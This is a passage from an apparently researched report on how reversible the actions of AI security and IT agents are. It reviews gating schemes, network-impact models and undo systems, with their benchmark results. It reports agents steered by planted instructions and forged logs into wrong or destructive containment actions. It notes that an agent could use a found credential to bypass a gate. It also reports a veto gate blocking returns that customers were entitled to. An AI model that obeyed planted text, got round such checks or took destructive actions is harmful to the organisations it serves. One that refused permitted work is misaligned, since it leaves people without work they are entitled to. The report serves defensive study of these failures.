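None of these tests measures *C*. OpenSec deducts half a point for isolating the wrong host, whether it is a spare laptop or the payroll server, and deducts nothing for wrong isolations after the second. Canale counts wrongful isolations but does not estimate their cost or track recovery from them.

OpenSec also gives the agent no command for releasing a host or unblocking a domain, so it cannot test whether an agent would notice and correct a mistake or compound it by isolating something else. An agent that was wrong in half of all episodes but corrected its errors within a minute could be safer than one that was wrong half as often but never corrected its errors.

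The attacker in OpenSec moves through fixed stages, with a few alternative branches. It never wipes a disk or goes quiet for a month after a tip-off, so the test probably overstates the value of a correct containment against some real attackers. Unlike most real companies, the one in Canale has complete logs for every system and keeps the records linking people to their devices in order, so Canale treats its good results as best cases.

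In a simulation, the testers also know which alerts are real. In a company, an analyst may never discover that a quarantined file was harmless or that a blocked address belonged to a supplier, and the mistake then counts as a success. An organisation can estimate *p* better by letting the agent propose actions for a few weeks without carrying them out, and having people investigate a random sample of the proposals. This trial would help little in estimating *C*, because nothing gets switched off. To measure time to restore and residue, the organisation has to carry out the action and then undo it, which a later section covers.

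## Rating actions with hand-written labels: Reversibility Classes and POLAR

An organisation can learn how hard an action is to undo by taking it and then reversing it, but an agent has to decide before then whether to act. People can give the agent an estimate in advance by going through its tools and writing down how well anyone could undo the effects of each one. Two systems published in the autumn of 2026 work this way. Reversibility Classes, the rating scheme by Waghmare and Sufi, sorts proposed actions into five classes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of commands that would reverse the action and scores it from 0 to 1. Both systems check an action before the agent takes it and don't consult a language model at that moment, so a persuasive email or a forged log entry cannot mislead a model into lowering the rating.

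### Five classes and a pessimistic default

| Class | Name | Which actions belong to it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Those that change nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | Those that meet the three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable | Those for which a known further action reaches an acceptable substitute at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
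| R3 | Hard to recover | Those whose recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, plus changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Those that disclose something, destroy it beyond recovery or have other effects that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

Whoever writes a tool's record first assigns the class that fits the worst thing the tool can do. Rules can then lower the class for narrower uses, based on the call's arguments, which are the details the agent passes to the tool. For example, if a file-editing tool has an option to preview an edit without making it, a rule can rate calls with that option R0. The system applies the first matching rule. If an argument is missing or unexpected, the original class usually stands.

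A rule that lowers the class has to describe a form of the call that is known to be harmless, not just check that the call contains no dangerous word. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

A tool that nobody has rated gets R4, unless it carries safety hints from a source the operator trusts. The safety rule at PocketOS covered only one kind of command. An R4 default would have stopped the volume deletion there if the command had to pass through the gate. No rating scheme can stop an agent that finds a credential and sends the command by another route.

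An organisation can also lower an action to R1 by saving the prior state first. It declares what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep the copy, and the agent may proceed only after the system confirms that the copy exists. The copy justifies a lower class only for changes to what it contains. Saving a private file, for example, justifies a lower class for editing that file, but not for payments, changes to access or any automation that the edit sets off. No copy can lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier checks that somebody has promised and confirmed a copy, but it does not make the copy and cannot verify that it is complete.

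### Thirty of thirty-one

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft and audit ratings for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. They put 333 of the tools in R0, 115 in R4, and only 31 in R1.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including every tool in R1 and R2. He rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence.

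| Draft class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The overall match of about 51% makes the registry look worse than it is, because the sample contains so many tools from the small middle classes. If each class were weighted by its size in the registry, the match would be about 74%. But the disagreement is worst in R1, where it matters most because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something on its own authority. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class.

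The review does not settle which ratings are right. Sufi is a co-author of the scheme, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI's proposals in batches. In at least one proposal, the AI wrongly rated a browser tool as harmless, overlooking an option for naming an output file. Waghmare and Sufi disclose this and decline to call the result independent agreement. They attribute the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could carry out the recovery and whether to count a possible failure. If one of the people who wrote the definitions can reach such different ratings with them, two companies probably will too.

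MCP tools can also carry their own safety hints, which mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world" (dealing with things outside a closed system). Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools and found that 118 (24.5%) differed from the registry. Some differences are unavoidable because no combination of hints translates to R2. For 61 tools, whether a person has to approve the action depends on which source is used. Twenty of these need approval under the registry but not under the hints, including ten that the hints mark as read-only and the registry rates irreversible. The registry is itself a draft, so these disagreements are not necessarily errors in the hints.

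All 738 automated checks of the rules gave the expected class. This suggests that the software applies the rules correctly, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks cannot show that the rules are right.

### What the gate would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and counted the actions at which the gate would have paused to ask a person. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted text to steer the agent into doing what an attacker wanted. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks.

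The tested version of the gate also considers what the agent did earlier in the session. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. This version was compared with two simpler gates.

| Gate | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Pauses in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
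| Asks about anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

The gain of 11 more attack actions stopped for only nine more pauses depends entirely on the modelling choice to treat fetching a web page as a way of leaking data. A request for a page can carry stolen text in its address. When the researchers treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the number of attack actions stopped fell back to 18. The table leaves out another 18 runs in which the attack succeeded, because the researchers could not attribute the success to a particular action.

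The pauses are a heavy burden. Of 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without one. An analyst who gets that many requests may start approving them without reading, but the replay cannot measure this because it doesn't simulate anyone's answers. It also covers only one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks such as banking, travel booking and customer service. None of the runs involves responding to an intrusion.

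Saving files in advance helped very little. It removed 15 pauses, 14 of them in runs with a planted attack. The gate still stopped all 29 attack actions, but whether an agent can restore a file does not show whose instructions it is following.

Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the scheme reduces harm in real use or that their ratings are accurate across the registry. They also warn that a rating can become outdated when somebody changes the tool.

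### How POLAR scores an undo

POLAR replaces the five classes with relations between tools. A person, whom Kang and colleagues call the curator, writes these relations by hand for every tool that changes something. POLAR also keeps a separate record of the system's current state. It rebuilds this record at each turn from the database and the commands the agent has run, so the record does not depend on the model's own estimate of the state.

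In the table, *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and *loss* is the share of value the curator thinks the undo would not recover.

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
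| Compensation | Another tool undoes this one, at a named loss | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| External side effect | The tool delivers something, sends a message out or hands the case to a person | 0 |

When the agent proposes one or more actions, POLAR works backwards from the last:

1. It looks up every recorded way to undo each action and discards those whose conditions fail in the current state.
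2. It combines the rest into complete undo sequences.
3. It gives each sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. If no sequence reaches 0.80, it vetoes the action and sends a fixed refusal in place of the agent's message.

Rebooking a cancelled flight, for example, produces a new reservation number. The curator therefore records it as compensation for the cancellation, not as an exact inverse. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and passes. If the sequence also includes emailing the customer a travel certificate, that step and the whole sequence score 0.

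Under the weakest-step rule, a sequence with one irreversible step is rated by that step, even if the other nine are harmless. The rule handles losses that add up less well. Ten steps that each lose a tenth of the value score the same as one such step, whereas the recovery budget of Canonaco and colleagues would count all ten. POLAR does add up losses, but only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

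The scores are also coarser than they look. The 979 approved sequences had only four distinct scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81). Because the scores are so bunched, a small change in the threshold can greatly affect what passes. In a separate set of logged airline decisions, 36.6% had at least one option that passed at a threshold of 0.80, but only 17.6% did at 0.85.

### Better bookings, fewer returns

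Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Six models attempted 50 tasks three times in each domain, with and without the gate. Each cell in the table gives the average task reward, from 0 to 1, without the gate and then with it. The reward measures how well the agent did what the task required.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
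|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

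Reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations. The gate mostly helped weak models with airline bookings and hurt the two strongest models in five of their six combinations. This is probably because a weak model often proposes the wrong change, so refusing it does little damage, while a strong model is more often right. All six models are far behind the current frontier, so I doubt that such a strict veto would help a leading model today.

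In the shop, the gate most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because the curator had recorded external side effects for them. Customers are entitled to request all three. GPT-OSS-120B's average reward fell by more than half, and the gate blocked its attempts to return delivered items 150 times.

Task reward cannot show whether POLAR prevented harm. Reward falls if the gate blocks a harmless refund that the customer wanted, and stays the same if it blocks a damaging action in a task that the agent was going to fail anyway. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the rate of wrongful vetoes is unknown.

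It is also doubtful that the search for an undo caused the airline gains. Kang and colleagues reran the Qwen3-8B airline test with only exact inverses allowed. The airline's list contains no exact inverses, so this version blocked almost every change. It gained 0.087, against 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The two figures are too close to rank, and each gain was measured against its own comparison run, but a gate that blocks almost every change appears to do about as well as the full system.

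That would be a poor result in security. A passenger whose booking agent refuses to change a flight still has the original one, whereas a security agent that refuses to isolate a compromised laptop leaves the attacker with access to it.

### An account and a laptop under both schemes

Neither paper works through an example of a containment action. I applied their published rules to produce the ratings below for disabling an account and isolating a laptop.

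Reversibility Classes puts both actions in R3, as changes to access and availability, even if they are easy to undo. Under that rating, the computer that Defender isolated at QNET would have stayed connected until somebody approved the request. An organisation may lower the class if it records its reasons and the action discloses nothing. A saved copy of the account's settings would probably not justify this, because Waghmare and Sufi do not accept a saved file as grounds for lowering the class of an access change.

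R3 also does not distinguish a spare laptop from the payroll server. A rule could separate them only if the arguments showed the difference, and a machine name such as PC-114 does not. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge the related problem that R3 groups actions that need a human to recover together with every change to access or availability.

Both actions stay in R3 because Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for changes that outsiders notice only incidentally. Without that exception, they might belong in R4, since an alerted attacker cannot forget the change. In either class, a person would have to approve the action.

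POLAR's verdict depends on what the curator has written. The table shows four possible entries for isolating a laptop, with invented weights.

| What the curator records | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the laptop exactly reverses isolating it (*w* = 1) | 1.000 | Approve |
| Releasing it compensates for isolating it, with a loss of 0.15 for interrupted work (*w* = 0.95) | 0.808 | Approve |
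| The same, with a loss of 0.16 | 0.798 | Veto |
| Isolating it has an external side effect | 0 | Veto |

The laptop, the attack and the release command are the same in every row. Between the second and third rows, a change of 0.01 in a number the curator had to guess turns an approval into a veto.

Disabling an account works the same way. If the curator records only that enabling an account reverses disabling it, POLAR approves the action with a full score. It would have approved disabling the payroll clerk's account at 14:30 on pay day. If the curator instead records an external side effect, because a bank is waiting for the clerk's file, POLAR vetoes the action on every day of the month, even for staff who have never sent a file to a bank.

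It is less clear what happens if a curator records both relations. In the algorithm Kang and colleagues describe, an external side effect triggers a veto only if the tool has no recorded undo, so the account would still be disabled. But they also warn that omitting an irreversible relation can lead to a wrongful approval, which implies that recording it would prevent one. Their instructions make a double entry unlikely anyway. Curators work through a list of questions and stop at the first that fits, and "does another tool exactly undo this one?" comes before any question about the outside world. A curator who follows the list would label account disablement an exact inverse and never record the side effect involving the bank.

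POLAR can express one danger that a fixed class misses. If a single command can enable or disable accounts, the curator can label it with bounded reversibility, on the condition that another administrator can still sign in. POLAR would check this condition before each use and veto disabling the last working administrator's account. In Enriquez's test, that step left nobody inside the domain who could undo the rest. The check works only if the record of the current state lists the administrators and shows which of them can sign in.

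### Whose effects count

A hand-written label records its writer's view of which effects matter, and competent writers disagree. Labels can be inconsistent even within one organisation. Attic Security's *Disable Account* describes a measure that switches off an account and ends its open sessions, and calls it "reversible" because an administrator can re-enable the account. Attic Security's *Reset Password and Revoke Sessions* states that its measure "cannot be reverted", in part because nobody can reissue the revoked refresh tokens, the credentials that keep a session going. Both measures end sessions, but only the second label takes that into account.

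Each label makes sense to an administrator reading that page, but an agent comparing the two would conclude that disabling an account is milder than resetting a password. In fact, disabling an account locks the user out until someone intervenes, while a user whose password was reset may be able to set a new one without help.

MITRE, a research organisation that maintains widely used catalogues of attack and defence techniques, also describes the same act in two ways. In its defence catalogue, *Evict* defines account locking as "temporarily disabling user accounts". In its attack catalogue, *Account Access Removal* (2019) classes removing people's access as an impact on availability, and notes that attackers may do it before encrypting data, to impede recovery. Someone writing labels from the defence catalogue might well choose R1 for disabling an account, while the attack catalogue suggests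 R3.

These choices matter more when other software relies on the label. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that takes the label as given and uses it to decide whether to act directly, check first, try the action in a sandbox or ask a person. Harmful failures occurred in 7.02% of simulated tasks, and in 15.53% when the researchers removed the choice based on reversibility and left only checking.

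Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each safeguard works, and those assumptions partly determine the size of the effect. They also added errors to the agent's estimates of failure and consequence but describe adding none to the labels, so the simulation shows the benefit of correct labels. Only actions labelled irreversible can go to a person for approval, so a writer who wrongly labels an action reversible removes that check and could cause damage.

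### Expert material for better labels

Label writers can start from the eviction database that CISA released in 2025, which describes what security measures do and what can go wrong with them. CISA contracted MITRE to develop the database and offers it under an open licence. CISA's *Add Additional Countermeasures* lists 152 measures. Four entries show how useful the material can be.

| Measure | Harm that CISA mentions |
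|---|---|
| CISA's *Reboot Workstations* (2025) | Traces of malware in memory disappear; with ransomware, the user may lose data permanently |
| CISA's *Reboot Servers* (2025) | Applications go down; stalled ransomware may restart; decryption keys held in memory disappear |
| CISA's *Reset Service Account Passwords* | Programs that depend on the account may crash, and scheduled tasks fail |
| CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host* | Data entered since the last clean backup may disappear |

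The database entries show that a reboot can do harm, though a general-purpose label writer could easily rate it harmless because the machine comes back by itself. The entry on service accounts describes the same kind of downstream damage as the clerk's failed timesheet transfer.

Other entries are less detailed. CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025) lists only one risk, disruption of business operations. It suggests an optional forensic copy during isolation, and its introduction notes that malware may continue automated actions without live contact with the attacker. It doesn't warn that the attacker may notice the isolation or that malware may respond to the lost connection by destroying data. A curator who copied only the listed risk would therefore omit two of the main kinds of residue. The loss of evidence from rebooting a workstation is also mentioned in the advice on preparation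 rather than among the risks, so a curator has to read the whole entry.

One entry can cover several actions that need different labels. In its entry on disabling an administrator's account, CISA tells responders to run the disabling command and reset the password twice, and later to delete the account if it existed only for privileged access and they can safely remove it. Re-enabling the account would reverse the disabling command but not the deletion. If the whole entry had a single "reversible" label, an agent working through it could disable the account and then delete it.

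The entries also have no fields for the inverse command, who may run it or how long recovery takes. Waghmare and Sufi want a recovery record to list the affected state, the agent's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which it works. It would make sense to take the known harms from CISA's database and have each organisation fill in the rest for its own systems. It would also help to have a separate entry for each kind of harm, with "not considered" as a permitted answer, because a blank in a single overall label looks the same as a finding of no harm.

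Labeling an action requires information about its target as well as the tool. CISA advises responders to establish a machine's type, function and owner before isolating it. The isolation command is the same for every machine on the network, so a label attached to the command cannot contain these details. They have to come from a description of the network.

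## Predicting an action's consequences from a model of the network

An agent with a map of which people and services depend on which machines can test an action on the map before taking it. To predict the effects of isolating a machine, the agent removes that machine from the map and counts what would stop working.

Choosing a response to an intrusion by its predicted consequences is called cost-sensitive intrusion response, and the idea is more than twenty years old. In *Evaluating the Impact of Automated Intrusion Response Mechanisms*, Toth and Krügel (2002) sought to prevent responses that do more damage than the attack. They modelled the network, calculated how each possible response would affect legitimate users, and chose the least disruptive one that still met the security requirements. Most response systems of the time instead looked up a fixed countermeasure for each kind of attack.

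### Counting what stops working

Suppose a company has 60 employees, each with a workstation. Everyone uses the mail server and the file server, and five people also use the payroll server. The workstations find all three through one DNS server. That makes 60 × 2 + 5 = 125 working links between a person and a service. The disruption from isolating a machine is the number of links that break.

| What the agent isolates | Links broken, of 125 |
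|---|---|
| One workstation outside payroll | 2 |
| Ten workstations outside payroll | 20 |
| The payroll server | 5 |
| The mail server | 60 |
| The name server | 125 |

Isolating the name server breaks more than six times as many links as isolating ten workstations.

If the company adds a second name server, isolating either one breaks nothing, but isolating the other afterwards breaks all 125 links. An agent that calculates the effect of isolating each server in advance and then isolates both will cause an outage it did not predict. It has to recalculate after every action, as with the last administrator's account in Enriquez's test.

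The count should also be multiplied by how long the links are down. Half an hour without the name server loses 62.5 link-hours, while isolating ten workstations for an eight-hour day loses 160. The count also treats all links as equal, so the payroll server ranks as the least important even on pay day. A company can give links different weights at different times, but someone has to choose them.

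Counting broken links has another flaw: doing nothing always scores zero. Kheir and co-authors complained in *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response* (2010) that existing cost models favoured availability over confidentiality and integrity. An earlier model by Kheir, Debar and colleagues, in *Cost evaluation for intrusion response using dependency graphs* (2009), tracks how harm to all three spreads through the graph. If an attacker controls the server that checks passwords, for example, everyone's mail may still work but is no longer private. The model can therefore estimate the harm from an attack as well as from a response, and compare the two.

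Debar (2015), in *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response*, describes two uses of such a graph. A defender can follow it down from a threatened service to find places to act, then follow it up from any of those places to see who else acting there would harm.

### Dependencies nobody wrote down

The calculation is easy once the graph exists, but few companies have a complete one. *Approaches to Modeling the Impact of Cyber Attacks on a Mission* (2017) describes a tool that learns dependencies from network traffic. The tool found some that the network's administrators had not known about, which is a good argument for using such tools. The paper also notes a dispute over whether automated discovery alone can build a complete model.

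There are good reasons to doubt predictions based on observed traffic. A tool that records traffic for two weeks has slightly less than an even chance of capturing a job that runs once a month, and it will probably miss the traffic of a backup server used only in emergencies. It can also report false dependencies, because a program may contact a server regularly and still work normally without it.

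Some dependencies don't appear in network traffic. A tool could detect that the payroll clerk's account sends a file to a bank, but someone in the payroll department has to supply the fact that the bank stops accepting files at 15:00.

### SENTINEL-RL and its untested safeguards

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, September 2026) proposes a security agent that works from a graph of who signs in to which machine. After an alert, the agent condenses the part of the graph within two steps of the suspicious machine into 64 numbers. A policy trained by trial and error then chooses an action. It can query the software on the machines, the user directory, a database of known threats or the firewall, or it can give a verdict. A language model writes an explanation for the analyst.

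Around this core, the paper describes three safeguards that bear on reversibility:

- The agent may contain a threat on its own only through "reversible" measures, such as quarantining an inbox. A person must approve the rest.
- For every action it proposes, the agent must write a script that reverses it, which an analyst can run with one click.
- Before any containment, the agent tries the command on a simulated copy of the network, often called a digital twin, and looks for cascading failures. One example is quarantining the only working name server.

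The last of these is a modern version of Toth and Krügel's idea. But the paper reports no results for any of the three.

| Part of the system | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Loading 24 million sign-in records into the graph | 14.2 minutes |
| Raising an alert | Under 2.5 seconds in all 50 trials |
| Detecting staged attacks in eight days of unseen data | Precision 0.91; found 87% of attack events |
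| From first warning to a written recommendation | Median 6.33 seconds |
| Reversible-only rule, reversal scripts, simulated copy | None |

The abstract describes the 6.3-second response time as a full cycle that includes human approval, but the paper's breakdown ends when the language model finishes writing and includes no time for anyone to read the recommendation. The policy chooses only among ways of investigating or concluding, so its tests don't measure how well the agent would choose between isolating a host and disabling an account.

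The paper is also inconsistent about what the agent may do alone. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require a person's approval for every change to infrastructure in one place, but let reversible containment run automatically in another. They class cutting off a live session as reversible and disconnecting a host as irreversible. Judged only by whether an inverse command exists, these labels should be swapped, because an analyst can reconnect a host but nobody can resume the session. The classification makes more sense if "irreversible" means "disruptive", but then the label doesn't show whether a reversal script can undo the action.

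A simulated copy of the network is a sensible way to predict an action's consequences, but which consequences it can predict depends on what the copy contains. A graph of sign-ins, for example, shows that a clerk uses the payroll server but not what happens if she loses access.

### Agent-Lock and the records it trusts

Many companies already keep some of the necessary information in other systems. Agent-Lock, Addington's proposed guardrail, checks each action by a language-model agent against three kinds of record. An asset register ranks machines by importance, an identity register lists people's roles, and change records show approved maintenance and periods when nobody should change anything. Agent-Lock then applies fixed rules to allow the action, block it or send it to a person.

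Agent-Lock's strictest rule blocks any disruptive action against a Tier 0 asset, the most important kind, such as a domain controller. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the register as Tier 0. Reversibility Classes has a similar pessimistic default, but for unknown tools rather than unknown targets.

Addington proves that no action the system carries out can disrupt a Tier 0 asset, under these assumptions:

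- the register ranks every Tier 0 asset correctly;
- commands have no side effects beyond those in the model;
- an attacker can tamper with at most one log record per decision, and cannot change the register or the rules.

The proof is short because the rule blocks these actions whatever the logs contain. The main difficulty is whether its assumptions hold. The prototype updates its asset register hourly and then caches the results for up to an hour, so a server that takes on a critical role at 9:00 could still count as ordinary until nearly 11:00. The assumption about side effects excludes the downstream harm that many "reversible" actions cause. The rule also prevents the agent from ever isolating a domain controller, even one that an attacker has taken over.

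Addington tested the checks on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. Twenty were clear threats, 15 were unusual but harmless, 10 contained planted instructions, and 5 contained forged logs that implicated the company's own machines.

| | GPT-4 without guardrail | With Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action taken against a clear threat | 98% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action, harmless incidents | 14% | 0% |
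| Wrong or destructive action, planted or forged logs | 22% | 0% |

The guardrail wrongly rejected 6% of valid actions and added about 54 milliseconds to each decision. Without a check on where the evidence came from, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded, because the resulting orders were in the correct format. The results are encouraging, but zero failures in 30 harmless or deceptive cases is compatible with a true failure rate of around 10%, and Addington wrote both the cases and the rules.

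Addington has so far tested only Agent-Lock's checks on single plans, not its rules for sequences of actions, which would be more useful against a problem like Enriquez's. One of these rules limits how many disruptive actions the agent may take in a given period. Another blocks any sequence that would cut off the company's monitoring or sign-in systems, which might preserve the access needed to undo an action.

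A company could protect a payroll clerk by listing pay day in its change records as a period when an agent must ask before disabling the account of anyone in payroll. This works only if somebody in payroll knows that the calendar of these periods exists.

### STRATUS and the guarantee that things get no worse

Prediction matters less if an agent can try an action, see whether it helps and undo it if it doesn't. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a language-model IT agent that repairs cloud systems this way. The agent works on Kubernetes, a platform that runs programs across many machines and keeps adjusting them to match a stored description, so it can often undo a change by restoring the old description.

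STRATUS measures how bad an outage is with a severity score:

severity = *w₁* × alerts + *w₂* × broken service commitments + *w₃* × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a total crash has infinite severity. Each attempted repair is a transaction, meaning a group of commands that the system keeps or reverses as a whole:

1. The agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. Each time it changes something, it puts the action and the earlier state of the affected part on top of a stack.
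3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise a separate undo agent works down the stack, reversing the newest change first.
5. If the problem remains, the agent tries another plan, up to nine more times.

An undo has to reverse the agent's changes starting with the most recent. If the agent changed a setting from A to B and then from B to C, the undo has to restore B before A, or the setting would end up at B.

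Chen and colleagues prove that, between transactions, the severity never exceeds its level at the start of the incident. This is because observing the system changes nothing, a repair that the agent keeps cannot have raised the severity, and reversing a repair restores the previous state. The proof assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time, that transactions have a limited length, and that the undo restores the recorded state exactly.

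That last assumption covers most of what an operator would want proved. To help make it hold, STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo and makes some others recoverable, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult when an application stores its own data or interacts with outside systems.

The guarantee also does not cover what happens during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers would be affected in the meantime. The proof also assumes that the system stays the same when nobody is changing it, but in a metastable failure the queues can keep growing on their own. Finally, the score may come too early to reflect the damage. For example, workstations cache a name server's recent answers for a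 while, so a repair that disabled the server could look harmless at first.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. The table shows how many it repaired with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 9 |

The best competing agent repaired six of the AIOpsLab problems. Undo seems to explain STRATUS's lead on that benchmark, because new attempts seldom succeeded when the changes from a failed one were still in place. Undo made no difference on ITBench. Restarting the affected programs cleared the simulated fault in eight of the ITBench problems, but Chen and colleagues admit that this may not work on real faults that persist. The evidence for undo therefore rests on six extra repairs in one small benchmark.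 It shows that undo helped the next attempt, but not that every undo restored the earlier state exactly. STRATUS was also slow, averaging 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with less than four for the best competitor.

A stronger model would probably get more repairs right the first time and need to undo them less often. Evidence from real companies is still scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review from November, found that the evidence for this and similar practices came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

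STRATUS's rule would be dangerous for containment without a different severity score. Isolating an infected server makes it unavailable, which could raise the score and cause the agent to release the server again. Isolation could also silence the server's alerts and lower the score while an intruder remains active elsewhere.

### Saving the old state in case someone needs it

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a more modest approach to undo. Before an agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves a copy that the agent cannot alter. Nothing then measures whether the system got worse, so a person has to notice the damage and order the restoration.

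By default, Chronicle keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest first, an agent that changes 20 files an hour will displace any given copy in about five hours, so damage done in the evening could be impossible to undo by morning. A busy organisation would need a much higher limit.

Fokou claims that no action within the system's control is irreversible, but concedes that Chronicle cannot reverse sent emails, published messages or requests to outside services. He recommends human approval before such actions. STRATUS similarly refuses commands that it cannot undo. Only some of the effects of containment can be undone.

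Fokou reports that Parallax blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. These figures measure how well it blocks attacks, not whether the effects of an attack can be reversed. Of the three attacks that got through, one deleted a temporary file, which Chronicle might have restored. Another sent data to an outside address, and Chronicle could not have recalled that data.

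Research on agents with any kind of rollback is rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, or about 6%, offered a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. These are mostly research works, so the 6% does not estimate how common rollback is in commercial products. It also combines reversing an agent's own memory, unwinding a half-finished task and undoing effects on the outside world, the last of which Ding and colleagues consider rarer still.

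A rollback can cause new harm. An agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint may repeat a request to an outside service in slightly different words, and the service may treat it as a new request. For example, a restored payroll agent could pay everyone twice.

### Learning which states an agent can leave

An agent can learn from experience which situations it can get out of, instead of relying on a written list of dependencies. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots to do a task and to return to their starting position. The part that learned to return also estimated its chance of getting back. If that estimate was too low for a proposed move, the robot abandoned the attempt and went back while it still could.

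Grinsztajn and colleagues used a simpler signal in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). They trained a program to guess which of two observations from an agent's past came first. If the order is easy to guess, the change probably can't be undone, as when a vase breaks. If the program does no better than chance, the agent can probably move freely between the two states.

Both methods need a great deal of experience, including failures, and no company will let an agent repeatedly isolate its name server to learn the consequences. Training in a simulated network would avoid the damage, but the agent would not learn about anything the simulation leaves out. Company records could also mislead the second method. Disabling an account might look irreversible because accounts disabled for departing staff usually stay disabled. If the agent learned only from false alarms, where analysts soon re-enable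 the account, disabling it might look harmless.

### Staff and attackers who react

A dependency graph shows that people will lose a service, but not how they will respond. In the real incident that Enriquez described, analysts mistook Defender's containment for an attack. Staff who lose the file server may send documents through personal email, and a clerk who can't sign in may borrow a colleague's password. Restoring the service does not remove the documents from personal email or make the password secret again.

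People's reactions to an action can also delay its reversal. If isolating the small company's name server leads 12 of the 60 employees to call the help desk, the only technician on duty could spend two hours on the phone at ten minutes per call. The same technician may have to release the server. A model could include such an estimate, but the company would have to get the numbers from past outages.

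Attackers are harder to model because they choose their reactions to defeat the defender. Vallabhaneni and colleagues recognise that isolating a machine may only make an intruder move to another. A graph of sign-ins can show which machines a stolen account could reach, and an agent could use it to compare how many routes each response would close. But the graph cannot show a route that nobody has discovered. A simulated copy of OPM's network in May 2014 could have contained every account and machine that the agency knew Hacker X1 was using. Removing them all in the simulation would have looked like a complete eviction, because the copy would not have included Hacker X2, whom the agency had not yet detected.

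## Testing whether a claimed undo works

A hand-written label or network map gives an agent a prediction about what it can undo. The most direct way to check it is to carry out the action, undo it and see what was restored. Researchers rarely do this. Ding and colleagues note that AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks in which agents change records in simulated applications, score whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

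### Putting the file back and losing a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi would let agents act alone on changes the agents can reverse exactly. They tested some of their own ratings in experiments. In one set, they changed a text file and then undid the change using three methods. In some trials, a simulated colleague edited the file between the change and the undo.

| After the agent's edit | Put the saved file back | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Merge |
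|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit erased | Undo left to a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit erased | Undo left to a person | Undo left to a person |

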